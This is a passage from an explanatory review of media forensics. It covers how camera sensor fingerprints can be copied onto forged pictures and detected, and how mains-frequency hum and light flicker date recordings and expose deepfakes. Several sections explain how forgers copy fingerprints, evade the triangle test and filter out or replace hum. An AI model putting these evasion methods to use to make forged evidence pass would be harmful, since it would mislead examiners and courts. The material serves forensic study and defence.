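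The pooled test performed better, as this reasoning would suggest. When every candidate was a stolen photograph, it detected at least 95.9% of the plain copies. It detected up to 88.3% of the scattered copies made from 200 or 300 photographs, but on average fewer than 53.4% of them when no more than 40% of the candidates were stolen. The test is therefore less effective for an owner with a large archive if the forger used only a small part of it.

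*An improved statistic for the pooled triangle test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo-Garcia and Tondi, 2018) strengthened the pooled test by using the fact that copying can only raise the correlations. It weights photographs above the line differently from those below it. This helped most where the original test was weakest, with many stolen photographs and a small disputed picture.

The same year, a partly different team greatly reduced the pooled test's accuracy with a new way of estimating the fingerprint in blocks (Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues, 2018, *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification*). A randomised version of this attack kept most of its effect when the examiner adapted the pooled test to it. The test's performance depended heavily on how many photographs the examiner checked relative to the number the forger had used, which an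 examiner usually doesn't know.

### Visible leftovers

The content of photographs used to make a fingerprint estimate is sometimes recognisable in it. In *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González constructed an extreme case by estimating a fingerprint from 24 dark pictures from a phone and one photograph containing text. The text and the outlines of objects were still visible in the estimate.

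They then made a more realistic fingerprint from 25 photographs by a Nikon camera and copied it onto a picture from a different Nikon. A car from one of the 25 photographs appeared in the residual of the forged picture, in the middle of the sky. The car was still visible when they had saved all the pictures as JPEGs at quality 92. An examiner who found such a ghost would not need any of the stolen photographs to detect the forgery. This was a single illustration, though, and nobody has measured how often the ghosts are clear enough to find.

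A better denoising filter would leave less picture detail in the residuals, and so in the copy. When Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González replaced the classic filter with a more sophisticated one, their minimum estimate of the leaked information fell by 2% to 23%, depending on the camera. Using more photographs reduced it further. They also tried to tell which photographs had gone into a fingerprint. This was easier with 25 photographs than with 50, and the attempt consistently failed for one of their cameras, a Canon 600D.

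### A test on simulated sensors

In November 2026, Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute released software that lets examiners try the copy attack and a version of the triangle test on their own material. The accompanying paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, describes 100 trials with simulated sensors of 128 by 128 pixels. In each trial, the forger copied a fingerprint from ten pictures taken with camera A onto a picture taken with camera B, just strongly enough to reach a PCE of 60.

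This version of the test works without a fingerprint made by the owner. For each pair of stolen pictures, it multiplies three correlations: the disputed picture with each of the two, and the two with each other. The highest product becomes the score, which the software expresses as a distance from the typical score of pictures from unrelated cameras.

The AUC was 0.999. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent pictures caught every forgery, and one that wrongly flagged 1% caught 99%. But the innocent pictures' scores did not follow a bell curve, so a cut-off of three standard deviations, which should flag about one innocent picture in 700, flagged 13 in 100. An examiner who relied on that cut-off would often declare an authentic picture forged, so Geradts recommends setting the threshold from the scores of real comparison pictures. The thresholds from the simulation do not apply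 to real cases.

The set-up favours the examiner. The forger used only ten pictures, so a tenth of each one's residual went into the copy, and the examiner had exactly those ten pictures. The forger did nothing to hide the copy from the triangle test, and no JPEG compression or phone software disturbed the residuals.

The innocent pictures are also a problem because they came from camera B. They do not match camera A's fingerprint, so nobody would need a triangle test to clear A's owner. A picture that camera A really took is harder to clear. It shares A's pattern with all ten stolen pictures, which raises two of the three correlations, so this version of the test may well flag it as a forgery. The original test avoids this by predicting how strong the correlation should be if the camera did take the picture. Geradts did not test genuine pictures from camera A, so the AUC does not measure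 how well the software separates them from forgeries.

### The part of the fingerprint that JPEG destroys

An owner can also prepare for a forgery by publishing only JPEG files. JPEG compression converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency components and rounds them, the finest detail most coarsely. At common quality settings, this rounds much of the finest detail to zero, which removes the matching part of the camera's fingerprint. A forger working from those files can't recover that part, but the owner can get the whole fingerprint by taking uncompressed pictures.

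In their 2019 study *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints*, Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck tested how well this protects an owner. They call the lost part the fragile fingerprint. Their camera test filters the coarser components out of both the disputed picture and the reference fingerprint, then compares what is left. On 1,442 uncompressed pictures from six Nikon cameras, the test identified cameras as accurately with 28 of the 64 components as with the full fingerprint.

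How much the forger can learn depends on the quality setting of the published files, which runs up to 100:

- At quality 100, the forger can copy the fragile fingerprint, because very little rounding takes place.
- At 90 or lower, the defence generally holds, though an extremely strong copy can still produce a match if the test keeps 28 components.
- At 85, the test should keep only the 15 finest components. No strength of copy then produced a match, even though the forger had 4,648 photographs.
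- If the forger has compressed versions of the very pictures that the owner used for the reference fingerprint, the quality must be 70 or lower.

Quiring and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the lost components from the surrounding picture. Their program could not reliably recover even the sign of a lost value.

To see what JPEG quality people use, they collected 1.4 million files from Twitter, Instagram, Flickr and two other sites. The average quality was 83.5, with a standard deviation of 9.2. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the files were above 90, so an owner would need to check the quality settings of past uploads before relying on this defence.

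The larger limitation is that the disputed picture must be uncompressed. A JPEG file lacks most of the fragile fingerprint whether it is genuine or forged, so the test can't separate the two. Most disputed pictures reach an examiner as compressed copies from social media. The defence is useful when somebody offers an uncompressed "original" as proof, or when the owner can insist on seeing one. It also requires that the camera can save uncompressed pictures and that the owner keeps them private.

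The fragile fingerprint and the triangle test complement each other. In one experiment, the forger had 150 photographs at quality 90, and the examiner used the weaker, 28-component version of the fragile test. A faint copy of the fingerprint failed that test. When the copy was strong enough to start passing, the triangle test already identified more than half of the stolen photographs.

### Logging in with a phone's fingerprint

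The selfie-banking system that Mukherjee and Mohanty proposed had no protection against a copied fingerprint, unlike ABC, the earlier system by Ba and colleagues. In ABC, the customer registers with a single photograph. At each login, the bank's screen shows two QR codes in turn, each containing a summary of the transaction, random text and the time. The customer photographs both, and the server checks the codes and compares the pictures with the stored fingerprint. An attacker cannot log in with old photographs because the codes change every time.

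An attacker can photograph the codes with another phone and add the customer's fingerprint to the pictures. Both pictures then also contain the sensor pattern of the attacker's phone, so they resemble each other more than two pictures from the customer's phone would. The server rejects them if their correlation is too high. Goljan and colleagues compare two forgeries in much the same way.

The server has another check in case the attacker first tries to filter out the second phone's pattern. It hides faint random noise in each QR code, and this noise survives photographing but not the filtering. In 20 trials with filtering and 20 without, the two sets of scores did not overlap.

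Ba and colleagues tested the system on 16,000 pictures from 30 iPhone 6 and 10 Galaxy Note 5 phones:

| Phone | Wrong phone accepted | Right phone rejected | Genuine pair taken for a forgery | Forged pair accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 6 | 0.08% | 0.71% | 0% | 1.01% |
| Galaxy Note 5 | 0.16% | 0.94% | 0.14% | 0.64% |

They rejected the triangle test because the bank would need every photograph the customer had ever published, would have to check them all at each login, and could never be sure the set was complete. The customer might also not want to hand over the photographs. They considered the fragile fingerprint too slow to transmit, assuming it takes 300 uncompressed pictures. Quiring and colleagues point out that far fewer would do if the customer photographed a blank wall.

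Quiring and colleagues also found a gap in ABC. If an attacker photographs the two codes with different phones, the pictures share no second pattern, and the similarity check fails to detect the forgery.

ABC's thresholds would also be too low to reject the wrong phone among some recent models. To match a phone from one reference picture, Ba and colleagues set the PCE threshold at 7.4 for the iPhone and 13.1 for the Samsung. Because of shared software patterns, pictures from some recent phones score in the thousands against other phones of the same model. A bank could ask for raw pictures instead, but Ba and colleagues did not test ABC with them.

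### Networks that learn camera traces

The copy attack uses an explicit formula, but researchers have also trained neural networks to add camera traces. *SpoC*, by Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, tests this approach on generated images. One network modifies the image, and two others score the result, one on whether it still looks synthetic and the other on whether its traces resemble those of the chosen camera model. Training requires photographs from that model but no knowledge of the detectors the forger wants to fool.

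Four camera-model classifiers assigned 56% to 73% of the modified images to the intended model, compared with about 10% by chance. Before the modification, five detectors of generated images caught 76% to 99.9% of images from generators used in training. After it, they caught 4% to 46%. For images from two generators not used in training, the modification reduced the detection rate to 5% or less.

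This is a serious result for learned detectors, but SpoC adds the traces of a camera model, not of one sensor. Its network applies the same small filters across the whole image. A sensor fingerprint has a different fixed value at each of millions of positions, so such a network can hardly store it. *Neural noiseprint transfer* (Elliethy, 2023) also uses camera-model traces extracted by a network, and attacks both camera-model identification and the detection of edited areas.

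The evidence about individual sensors is thinner. Geradts cites a 2025 Springer paper, *Spoofing camera source attribution via PRNU transfer attacks*, as an extension of fingerprint transfer to synthetic pictures. The formula for the copy attack already works on generated pictures as well as photographs, so this extension is not a new danger by itself. Geradts is concerned that learned transfer may weaken the triangle test. A plain copy averages the residuals of the stolen photographs, so a fixed share of each residual ends up in the forgery. A trained network could instead learn to keep only what the photographs have in common.

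The network may not be able to remove the leftovers entirely. It can only learn a sensor's pattern from the same photographs, and with a limited number of them it can't separate the pattern perfectly from everything else. Its errors would still depend on those photographs, though perhaps in a way that a simple correlation would miss. Geradts tested only the plain copy and describes detecting learned transfer as an open problem.

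### How far each attacker gets

With a forger who does not know about the test, the only danger is an accidental match through a shared software pattern.

A forger who knows about the test but has no pictures from the camera can add realistic noise but cannot reproduce the camera's fingerprint. In a study of inpainting, Nebioglu and colleagues replaced the sensor noise that the editing tool had removed with simulated noise of the same statistical kind. The detector Corvi2023 was still right 83.3% of the time, far more often than when they restored the original pixels. Simulated noise would also fail a camera test, because it correlates with a particular sensor's fingerprint only by chance. Phones with a shared software pattern are an exception, since anyone can find that pattern in pictures from other phones of the same model. Examiners therefore need to remove it from the reference fingerprint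 before they can rule out this kind of forger.

A forger who has a camera's published photographs can produce a match to its fingerprint, so a high PCE alone is weak evidence that the camera took a picture. The triangle test restores some of the PCE's value if the owner has kept the published photographs and the forger used a few dozen of them. With several hundred photographs and a scattered copy, detection depends on pooling results from many candidate photographs and on a carefully measured false-alarm rate. No published test has combined these attacks with the heavy processing of current phones.

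The test can also count against an owner who disowns a genuine photograph. If the owner claims that someone copied the fingerprint, an examiner can compare every picture the owner has published with the disputed one. If none of them correlates too strongly with it, the fingerprint is very unlikely to be a plain copy made from a few of those pictures. It could still have been copied from hundreds of them, or from pictures the examiner doesn't have.

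Someone with access to the camera can avoid the triangle test. Goljan and colleagues mention a forger who borrows the camera, takes some pictures and deletes them from its memory card before returning it. The owner then has nothing to compare with the forgery unless a second forgery turns up. A forger who photographs a screen with the camera doesn't need to copy its fingerprint.

The camera's owner can also be the forger. Goljan and colleagues designed the triangle test for an innocent owner, who wants to expose the forgery and will readily supply old photographs and take new ones. If McConnell's staff had wanted to pass off a generated picture as genuine, they could have copied the fingerprint from unpublished pictures of a blank wall, and an examiner would have had to ask them for those pictures to run the test.

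## How mains-frequency traces date a recording

An examiner can run a mains-frequency test without the cooperation of whoever made the recording, because the reference comes from the power grid. A camera test needs the camera or pictures taken with it, which the owner can withhold. Catalin Grigoras, a Romanian researcher, proposed the mains-frequency method in 2005.

### Why the frequency wanders

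Power stations have to produce electricity as fast as people use it. When demand exceeds supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning generators, which slow down slightly, and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, it rises. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos*, relate the fluctuation to this imbalance and to the grid's inertia. In the form that power engineers use,

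d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ (*S* − *D*) / 2*H*

where *f*₀ is the nominal frequency, and *S* and *D* are the power supplied and demanded, as fractions of the grid's capacity. The inertia constant *H* is the number of seconds for which the spinning generators could deliver full power from their stored energy alone. If *H* is 5 seconds, a shortfall of 0.1% lowers a 50 Hz frequency by 0.005 Hz every second until the power stations respond.

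Grid operators continually correct the frequency towards its nominal value, so the deviations stay small. *Deterring Deepfake Attacks with an Electrical Network Frequency Fingerprints Approach* (Nagothu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of ±0.02 Hz for the eastern US grid. Other grids allow about ±0.1 Hz.

All the large generators on a grid are synchronized, so a change in frequency in one place reaches the rest of the grid almost immediately. One frequency log can therefore date recordings made anywhere on that grid. The United States has several separate grids, so a log from the eastern grid cannot date a recording made in Texas.

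Wind turbines and solar panels mostly feed the grid through power electronics, which don't add inertia the way a heavy spinning generator does. According to the formula, halving *H* doubles how fast the frequency changes after a given imbalance. The frequency of a grid with more wind and solar power should therefore fluctuate more, making recordings easier to date, unless fast-acting batteries smooth out the fluctuations. This prediction comes from the formula, and the accuracy studies below do not compare grids with different shares of wind and solar power.

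### How the hum gets into a recording

A recorder plugged into a socket picks up the mains frequency by electromagnetic induction. A battery-powered recorder's microphone can pick up the audible hum of nearby transformers and appliances. The hum usually contains harmonics, tones at whole multiples of the mains frequency, and some can be stronger than the 50 or 60 Hz tone itself. In the audio that Nagothu and colleagues measured, the signal-to-noise ratio was 9.8 at 60 Hz and 43.7 at 300 Hz, the fifth harmonic.

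Many recordings contain nothing at 50 or 60 Hz. Hua, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Robust ENF Estimation Based on Harmonic Enhancement and Maximum Weight Clique*, note that many recorders cut off sound below 100 Hz and that many smartphone apps do so without telling the user. The standard codec for ordinary phone lines transmits only 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes the mains tone and the next few harmonics. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Electric Network Frequency in Audio Using Multi-HCNet*, examined a call between Beijing and Wuhan in which the 50 Hz tone had disappeared but higher harmonics remained. After such filtering, their neural network, which uses the first 116 harmonics, had an average accuracy above 80% in detecting whether a recording contained a mains trace. Dating a recording is harder because the trace must also be measured accurately.

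A recording may also have no usable harmonics. The hum weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so an outdoor recording may contain no hum. Noise suppression in phones and call software removes steady background sounds, including mains hum. Moving the recorder towards or away from the source changes the hum's pitch through the Doppler effect. Walking towards a humming appliance at 1 metre per second raises a 50 Hz tone by about 0.15 Hz, seven times the usual deviation of the eastern US grid.

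### Extracting the trace

The examiner first reduces the recording to a few hundred samples a second and filters out everything except narrow bands around the mains frequency or its harmonics. The examiner then divides the result into overlapping windows and measures the frequency in each. Vatansever and colleagues, for example, used 20-second windows that started one second apart, which gives one frequency value per second.

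A Fourier transform breaks a signal down into its component frequencies and sorts them into slots. Each slot's width is one divided by the window's length, so a 16-second window has slots 1/16 = 0.0625 Hz wide. The eastern US mains frequency moves within a range of only 0.04 Hz, so it would stay in the same slot nearly all the time and the trace would look flat. Longer windows have narrower slots, but they also average out the changes the examiner wants to follow.

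One solution is to interpolate between slots. If the strongest slot has magnitude *b*, and the slots below and above it have magnitudes *a* and *c*, a parabola through the three points peaks at a distance of

½ (*a* − *c*) / (*a* − 2*b* + *c*)

slots from the centre of the strongest one. Suppose the strongest slot is at exactly 60 Hz, with a magnitude of 10, and its neighbours have magnitudes of 4 and 8. The formula gives ½ × (−4) / (−8) = 0.25, so the frequency is 60 + 0.25 × 0.0625, or about 60.016 Hz. Noise changes the three magnitudes and so moves the estimate.

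Harmonics also help, because a deviation of 0.02 Hz at 60 Hz becomes 0.1 Hz at the fifth harmonic, 300 Hz. The same 16-second window then spreads the eastern US range over about three slots instead of less than one. The examiner divides the result by five to recover the mains frequency. Speech and other sounds can drown out individual harmonics, so many programs weight each one by how far it stands out from the surrounding noise. Hua and colleagues go further and discard harmonics whose traces disagree with the rest.

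Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, calculated the frequency at each instant from how fast the phase of the hum (its position within a cycle) advances. This method produced a usable trace from 38% of the recordings in their test, compared with 10% for the windowed Fourier transform. More than 60% of the recordings still could not be dated, even though researchers had made the collection for studying mains traces.

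### Finding the time

To find the time of recording, a program slides the trace along the grid reference record and calculates the correlation at every position:

*r*(*k*) = Σ(*x*ₙ − *x̄*)(*g*ₙ₊ₖ − *ḡ*) / √[Σ(*x*ₙ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*g*ₙ₊ₖ − *ḡ*)²]

Here *x* is the recording's trace, *g* is the reference record, and *k* is the time offset between them. The averages *x̄* and *ḡ* cover the stretches being compared. Subtracting them removes the effect of an inaccurate recorder clock, which shifts the whole trace up or down by nearly the same amount. A clock that is off by 40 parts per million shifts a 50 Hz trace by 0.002 Hz. Finding the position with the smallest squared difference instead is quicker to calculate but sensitive to such shifts.

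A recording's mains-frequency trace may still correlate best with the grid's frequency record at the wrong time. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, using data from the central Chinese grid. Most earlier researchers had used recordings longer than 10 minutes without testing whether shorter ones would work.

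Without noise, a 10-minute trace had a correlation of at least 0.8 at about 1,000 positions in a one-week record, at least 0.9 at about 200 and at least 0.99 at about 30. Some of these were probably the true position shifted by a few seconds, since the frequency changes slowly. The slow changes also explain the other near matches. Nearly all the variation in the Chinese data occurs over periods longer than 100 seconds, so a one-minute trace is often little more than a gentle rise or fall, and a week contains many of those. When Hua and colleagues replaced the grid data with random numbers, almost no wrong position had a correlation above 0.5, even for a one-minute trace.

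They then added noise about 300 times as powerful as the hum and counted a match as correct if it was within 10 seconds of the true time:

| Length of recording | Length of record searched | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 70% |
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 20% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 minutes | Up to 3 weeks | About 90% |
| 8 minutes | 5.6 days | 100% |
| 32 minutes | 23 days | 100% |

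When the noise was 1,000 times as powerful as the hum, matching failed at every recording length tested. The conditions were otherwise favourable, because the researchers cut the test recordings from the reference record itself and added only simple random noise. A real recording also contains speech and comes from a different device than the reference record.

Even with a clear hum, an examiner could date the 25-second Moss clip only if they already knew, to within minutes, when it was recorded.

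An undated recording could come from any time in a year or more, but the searches by Hua and colleagues covered at most about 23 days. All 100 of their trials with 32-minute recordings succeeded, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. A year contains about 16 periods of 23 days. If the risk of a chance match is independent in each period, an error rate of 3% per period would reduce the success rate over a year to 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, while a rate of 0.1% would leave it at about 98%. One hundred trials are too few to distinguish these two error rates, so an examiner who searches a whole year should measure the risk with recordings of known date and similar length.

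The risk of a false match is much smaller when somebody claims a particular time, because the examiner then compares the trace with the record at only one position. Wyton and Rehman tested this on real audio recordings. Where they could extract a usable trace, the comparison separated true times from false ones perfectly (an AUC of 1). Over all 40 recordings, including those without a usable trace, the AUC was 0.774. If the 38% of recordings with usable traces refers to the same 40, the perfect result rests on about 15 recordings. Their search for unknown times was accurate to within a second, but covered only a 24-hour record.

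Dating a recording this way requires a log of the grid's frequency from the time the recording was made. According to Wyton and Rehman, records for the United Kingdom and continental Europe are public, access to US records is restricted, and China does not publish any. A laboratory can keep its own log with a transformer and a computer's sound card, as Hua and colleagues did for about three years, but it can't recover the frequency from before the log began.

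### Cuts and splices

The hum can also reveal an edit without any reference record, because a cut usually interrupts its cycle. Suppose somebody deletes 1.003 seconds from a recording with a steady 50 Hz hum. This removes 50 × 1.003 = 50.15 cycles. Removing 50 whole cycles doesn't shift the phase, but removing the other 0.15 of a cycle makes it jump by 0.15 × 360 = 54 degrees at the cut. The speech on either side may sound natural, but an examiner can find the jump by tracking the phase in short windows and looking for a sudden step.

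Deleting exactly one second would leave almost no jump in the hum's phase. But an editor who cuts between words ignores the hum, so the jump is equally likely to take any value. If noise hides jumps of less than 10 degrees in either direction, about 1 cut in 18 will go undetected. A forger who knows about the test can choose cuts that leave a smaller jump.

The same test can find inserted material. A passage from another recording rarely continues the hum at the right point in its cycle, and its hum may be stronger, weaker or missing. Researchers have looked for such breaks in recordings as short as 19 seconds, much shorter than dating requires. *1D-CNN-based audio tampering detection using ENF signals* calls such methods blind, as opposed to methods that compare the trace with a database.

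A reference log of the grid's frequency can also reveal longer deletions. If somebody removes ten minutes from the middle of an hour-long recording, the part after the cut matches the log ten minutes later than its position in the recording implies.

In *Detection of Audio Tampering Based on Electric Network Frequency Signal*, Hsu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected a database of mains traces from audio files and trained classifiers on it to recognise tampered recordings. Some of the team were staff of the forensic division of Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau.

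### Flickering light in video

Lamps on the mains brighten twice in every cycle, once for each direction of the current, so they flicker at 100 or 120 Hz. People don't notice this, but a camera can record it. Some LED lamps smooth the current so well that they hardly flicker, and daylight doesn't flicker at all.

A video has too few frames per second to capture a 100 Hz flicker directly, so the flicker appears at a lower frequency. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels seem to turn slowly in films. The apparent frequency is the difference between the flicker frequency and the nearest multiple of the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, the nearest multiple to 100 is 90, so a 100 Hz flicker appears at 10 Hz. A 120 Hz flicker appears at 0 Hz because 120 is a multiple of 30, so each frame records the lamp at the same point in its cycle.

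| Frames per second | 100 Hz flicker appears at | 120 Hz flicker appears at |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 Hz | 0 Hz |
| 25 | 0 Hz | 5 Hz |
| 29.97 | 10.09 Hz | 0.12 Hz |
| 30 | 10 Hz | 0 Hz |

Aliasing preserves the small deviations. If the mains frequency rises by 0.02 Hz, the flicker rises by 0.04 Hz, and in video at 30 frames per second a European lamp's flicker moves from 10 to 10.04 Hz. But flicker that aliases to zero or very near it is almost impossible to separate from slow changes in the scene. This affects common combinations such as 25 frames per second in Europe and 30 in the United States.

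A rolling shutter avoids the problem. Most phone cameras read each frame row by row, so each row records the light at a slightly different moment. At 30 frames per second and 1,080 rows, this gives 32,400 brightness values a second, more than enough to follow a 120 Hz flicker. However, the camera usually finishes reading the last row before the next frame begins, and it records nothing in between. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics*, calculated that a program that ignores this idle time will find the flicker at the wrong frequency. In European video at 30 frames per second, the strongest signal moves from 100 to 70 Hz once the idle time exceeds about 15% of each frame, and to 40 Hz once it exceeds about 45%, and it also gets weaker. Wyton and Rehman placed every row at its true time and left gaps for the idle periods, and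 their traces had an average correlation of 0.98 with a simultaneous recording of the mains.

Movement makes the flicker harder to measure because a person walking past a lamp changes the brightness much more than the flicker does. For *Electric Network Frequency Optical Sensing Devices* (2023), Moysiadis, Karantaidis and Kotropoulos filmed a white wall for eight minutes with the camera's anti-flicker setting off. From 1 metre away, the correlation between the frequency estimated from the video and the mains record was about 0.98. From 3.5 metres, it was 0.76 under a halogen lamp and 0.85 under an incandescent bulb, though other ways of estimating the frequency gave much better results at that distance. In ten-minute videos of people moving about indoors, it was 0.81 in a dim hallway, 0.87 in a cluttered room, and 0.73 in the same room with a weaker bulb. These correlations are probably higher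 than an examiner would get in real cases, because the researchers chose the filter settings that agreed best with the true mains record, which an examiner testing a claimed time cannot do.

An examiner can check whether a video contains a mains trace before trying to date it. Vatansever and colleagues' method divides the picture into patches of uniform colour and extracts a trace from the parts of each patch that don't move. If the traces match, the patches were probably under the same mains lighting. The method was tested on 160 two-minute clips from Turkey, half filmed under mains-powered lamps and half under other light such as daylight, candles or headlights. The best version distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.973.

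Lin and Zang (2025), in *Integrating 1D-CNN and Bi-GRU for ENF-Based Video Tampering Detection*, trained a network to find edits in one-minute clips without a grid reference record. Its accuracy was 91.3% for deleted frames, 94.6% for duplicated frames and 95.4% for inserted frames. The network uses the brightness of the rows directly, after a program has masked moving objects. It did much worse when given only the extracted mains trace, so it may also respond to sudden changes in the scene that are unrelated to the mains.

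Phase alone would miss some edits of this kind. In video shot at 25 frames per second on a 50 Hz grid, each frame lasts exactly four flicker cycles, so deleting whole frames leaves almost no jump in phase. On a 60 Hz grid, each frame lasts 4.8 cycles, so deleting one makes the phase jump by 72 degrees.

### Generated video also flickers

*Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) found that the presence of a flicker at 100 or 120 Hz did not indicate whether a video was real. Across 804 clips with a measurable signal near those frequencies, the signal's strength separated real from generated video with an AUC of 0.509, no better than guessing. The presence or absence of this flicker would be useful evidence about a well-lit indoor video if only real lamps produced it.

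Much of the signal comes from the frame rate. Automatic exposure and video compression make some frames slightly brighter than others. When a program lines up the rows of all the frames in one long series, these differences produce signals at every multiple of the frame rate. The fourth multiple of 25 is 100, and the fifth multiple of 24 is 120. A program that looks for the strongest signal near 100 or 120 Hz will then report a mains frequency even if there was no lamp. This is what it reported for five video generators:

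| Generator | Frames per second | Read as 50 Hz mains | Read as 60 Hz mains |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepVideo | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| Kling | 24 | 0% | 100% |
| Sora | 30 | 1% | 99% |
| HunyuanVideo | 24 | 2% | 98% |
| Veo 3 | 24 | 5% | 95% |

The same thing happened with real footage in a smaller set of clips from 13 sources, where all 346 clips with one of the common frame rates gave the reading expected from their frame rate. Wyton and Rehman recommend that examiners report the frame rate along with any mains frequency they read from a single short clip, or withhold the reading at the common frame rates. At an unusual rate such as 28 frames per second, no multiple of the frame rate falls near 100 or 120, and the program read a real 60 Hz recording correctly.

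A signal that comes from the frame rate follows the camera's clock rather than the grid, so it should not reproduce the changes in a grid reference record. Wyton and Rehman therefore rely on a match with the record and ignore whether a flicker is merely present. A video may also contain its own partial reference, since the same grid powers the lamps and the humming appliances. In one real recording, the light and sound traces had a correlation of 0.80.

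They also had an AI system make two recreations of a real scene from a 50 Hz region. Both flickered at 60 Hz, which they count as evidence that the recreations carry no trace of the real grid. This evidence is weak, because the frame rate alone could have produced the 60 Hz reading in a real or a generated video.

### Tests on deepfakes

Nagothu and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments using ENF to detect deepfakes. They made face-swapped videos with DeepFaceLab and synthetic speech with Descript, and compared the results with a simultaneous recording from a power socket. When they added a synthetic passage to a genuine voice recording, the correlation fell only in that passage, which showed where the forgery was. In the face-swapped video, the correlation fell throughout. These were individual examples, and the paper gives no error rates.

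*DeFakePro* (Nagothu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same team's system for video calls, which needs no grid record. Each participant's device extracts a mains trace from its own audio and video and sends it to the others. An algorithm picks the trace that agrees best with the rest as the reference, and the system flags anyone whose trace has a correlation with it below 0.8. On ten five-minute deepfake videos, the AUC was 0.95 or 0.96, depending on the resolution. A rival method that looks for generator artefacts scored between 0.94 and 0.98 but was about half as fast.

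Ten videos are too few to show how often the system would flag genuine callers as fake. The threshold of 0.8 would have rejected the genuine video that Moysiadis and colleagues filmed under a weak bulb. The participants also have to be on the same grid, so a genuine caller from London would not match a group in Paris.

The deepfake results also conflict with newer work. Nagothu and colleagues attribute the lower correlation in face-swapped video to small changes that the software made to pixels across the whole frame, including the background. Wyton and Rehman treat face swaps as undetectable by ENF, because the flicker in the rest of the scene is genuine. Which is right probably depends on the software. A program that pastes the new face into otherwise untouched frames leaves the background flicker as it was, just as an inpainting exchange leaves a camera's fingerprint in place.

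Wyton and Rehman also trained a small network to recognise a natural mains trace. It accepted 93% of the genuine audio recordings and all the genuine videos in their test. The researchers made the fakes for training by inserting faulty traces into recordings, such as traces with no drift or a sudden break, rather than by using AI generators. To detect altered faces, their full system relied on separate checks of the face, pulse and lip movements. On 90 clips, 40 of them real face swaps, the system was 48% to 52% accurate, depending on how it combined the checks.

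## Forging a mains-frequency trace

When Wyton and Rehman check a claimed recording time, they assume that a forger cannot supply the hum of the right grid at the right moment. They exclude anyone who splices real recorded hum into a fake. Whether the assumption holds depends mostly on when the forger makes the fake, because nobody knows the mains frequency in advance but anyone on the grid can measure it as it happens.

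### Forecasting the grid and measuring it

*Robustness of Electrical Network Frequency Signals as a Fingerprint for Digital Media* (2022) tested whether an attacker could forecast the frequency from past records. The researchers tried statistical methods, supervised learning and deep learning, and concluded that forecasting was infeasible. They did not prove this theoretically, so a better method might still succeed.

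Power engineers have had some success forecasting grid frequency. In *Predictability of Power Grid Frequency*, Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2020) based their forecasts on what followed past stretches that resembled the most recent one. These forecasts were more precise than the average daily pattern for up to an hour ahead. The model in *Physics-inspired machine learning for power grid frequency modelling* (2022) also beat the daily pattern, even when it used only data available a day ahead. These results don't contradict the infeasibility finding, because a forger needs a trace that follows the real ups and downs closely enough to pass a correlation test, while a grid operator benefits from any reduction in error.

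A simple model shows how quickly a forecast loses its value. Wyton and Rehman describe the frequency *X* as a quantity that wanders at random while the grid's controls pull it back towards its average *μ*:

*X*(*t* + Δ) − *μ* = e^(−*θ*Δ) (*X*(*t*) − *μ*) + random change

Here Δ is the time ahead, and *θ* measures how fast the controls act. The best forecast keeps the first term and ignores the random change. Its typical error, as a share of the frequency's usual spread, is √(1 − e^(−2*θ*Δ)). Suppose 1/*θ* is five minutes:

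| Time ahead | Correlation between forecast and true frequency | Typical error, as a share of the usual spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.997 | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.97 | 25% |
| 1 minute | 0.82 | 57% |
| 10 minutes | 0.14 | 99% |

A forecast ten minutes ahead is hardly better than always guessing the average. A forger therefore can't pass off a long fake prepared in advance, or an old genuine recording, as live. But a forger who produces a fake in real time doesn't need a forecast, because any wall socket on the grid supplies the frequency at that moment. Judging by the first row of the table, copying it a second late makes almost no difference.

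A forger has even more freedom with a file that surfaces later, because the grid's frequency is then on record. Withholding the official logs would not prevent this, since any recording made at the claimed time with a clear hum contains the same information. Proof that the file existed soon after the claimed time helps the examiner by limiting the time a forger had to work. If a recording supposedly ended at 10:00 and a witness uploaded it at 10:05, a forger would have had five minutes to finish it.

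*DEMA* (Nagothu, Xu and Chen, 2023) describes a system that could use such uploads. A broadcasting service compares the hum in each uploaded file with a map of grid frequencies, using the recording time in the file's metadata. If the metadata is missing, the system compares the traces in different parts of the picture with one another. The map does not stop a forger who has the same data, so the comparison is most useful for files uploaded soon after recording.

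### Replacing the hum in a real recording

Chuang, Garg and Wu (2012), in *How Secure are Power Network Signature Based Time Stamps?*, studied how someone could change the apparent date of a genuine recording. They used ten-minute recordings of speech, music and other sounds. In one example, filtering out the narrow band around 60 Hz reduced the trace's correlation with the mains record from 0.86 to −0.10, and listeners noticed no loss of quality.

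The filter left a gap in the sound's frequency spectrum that would reveal the removal. Noise as loud as the neighbouring frequencies filled the gap and hid it. Removal is the easier kind of forgery, because a recording can lack hum for many innocent reasons. But the original trace may survive at harmonics that the forger did not filter. The network by Li and colleagues, which analyses many harmonics at once, might still detect it.

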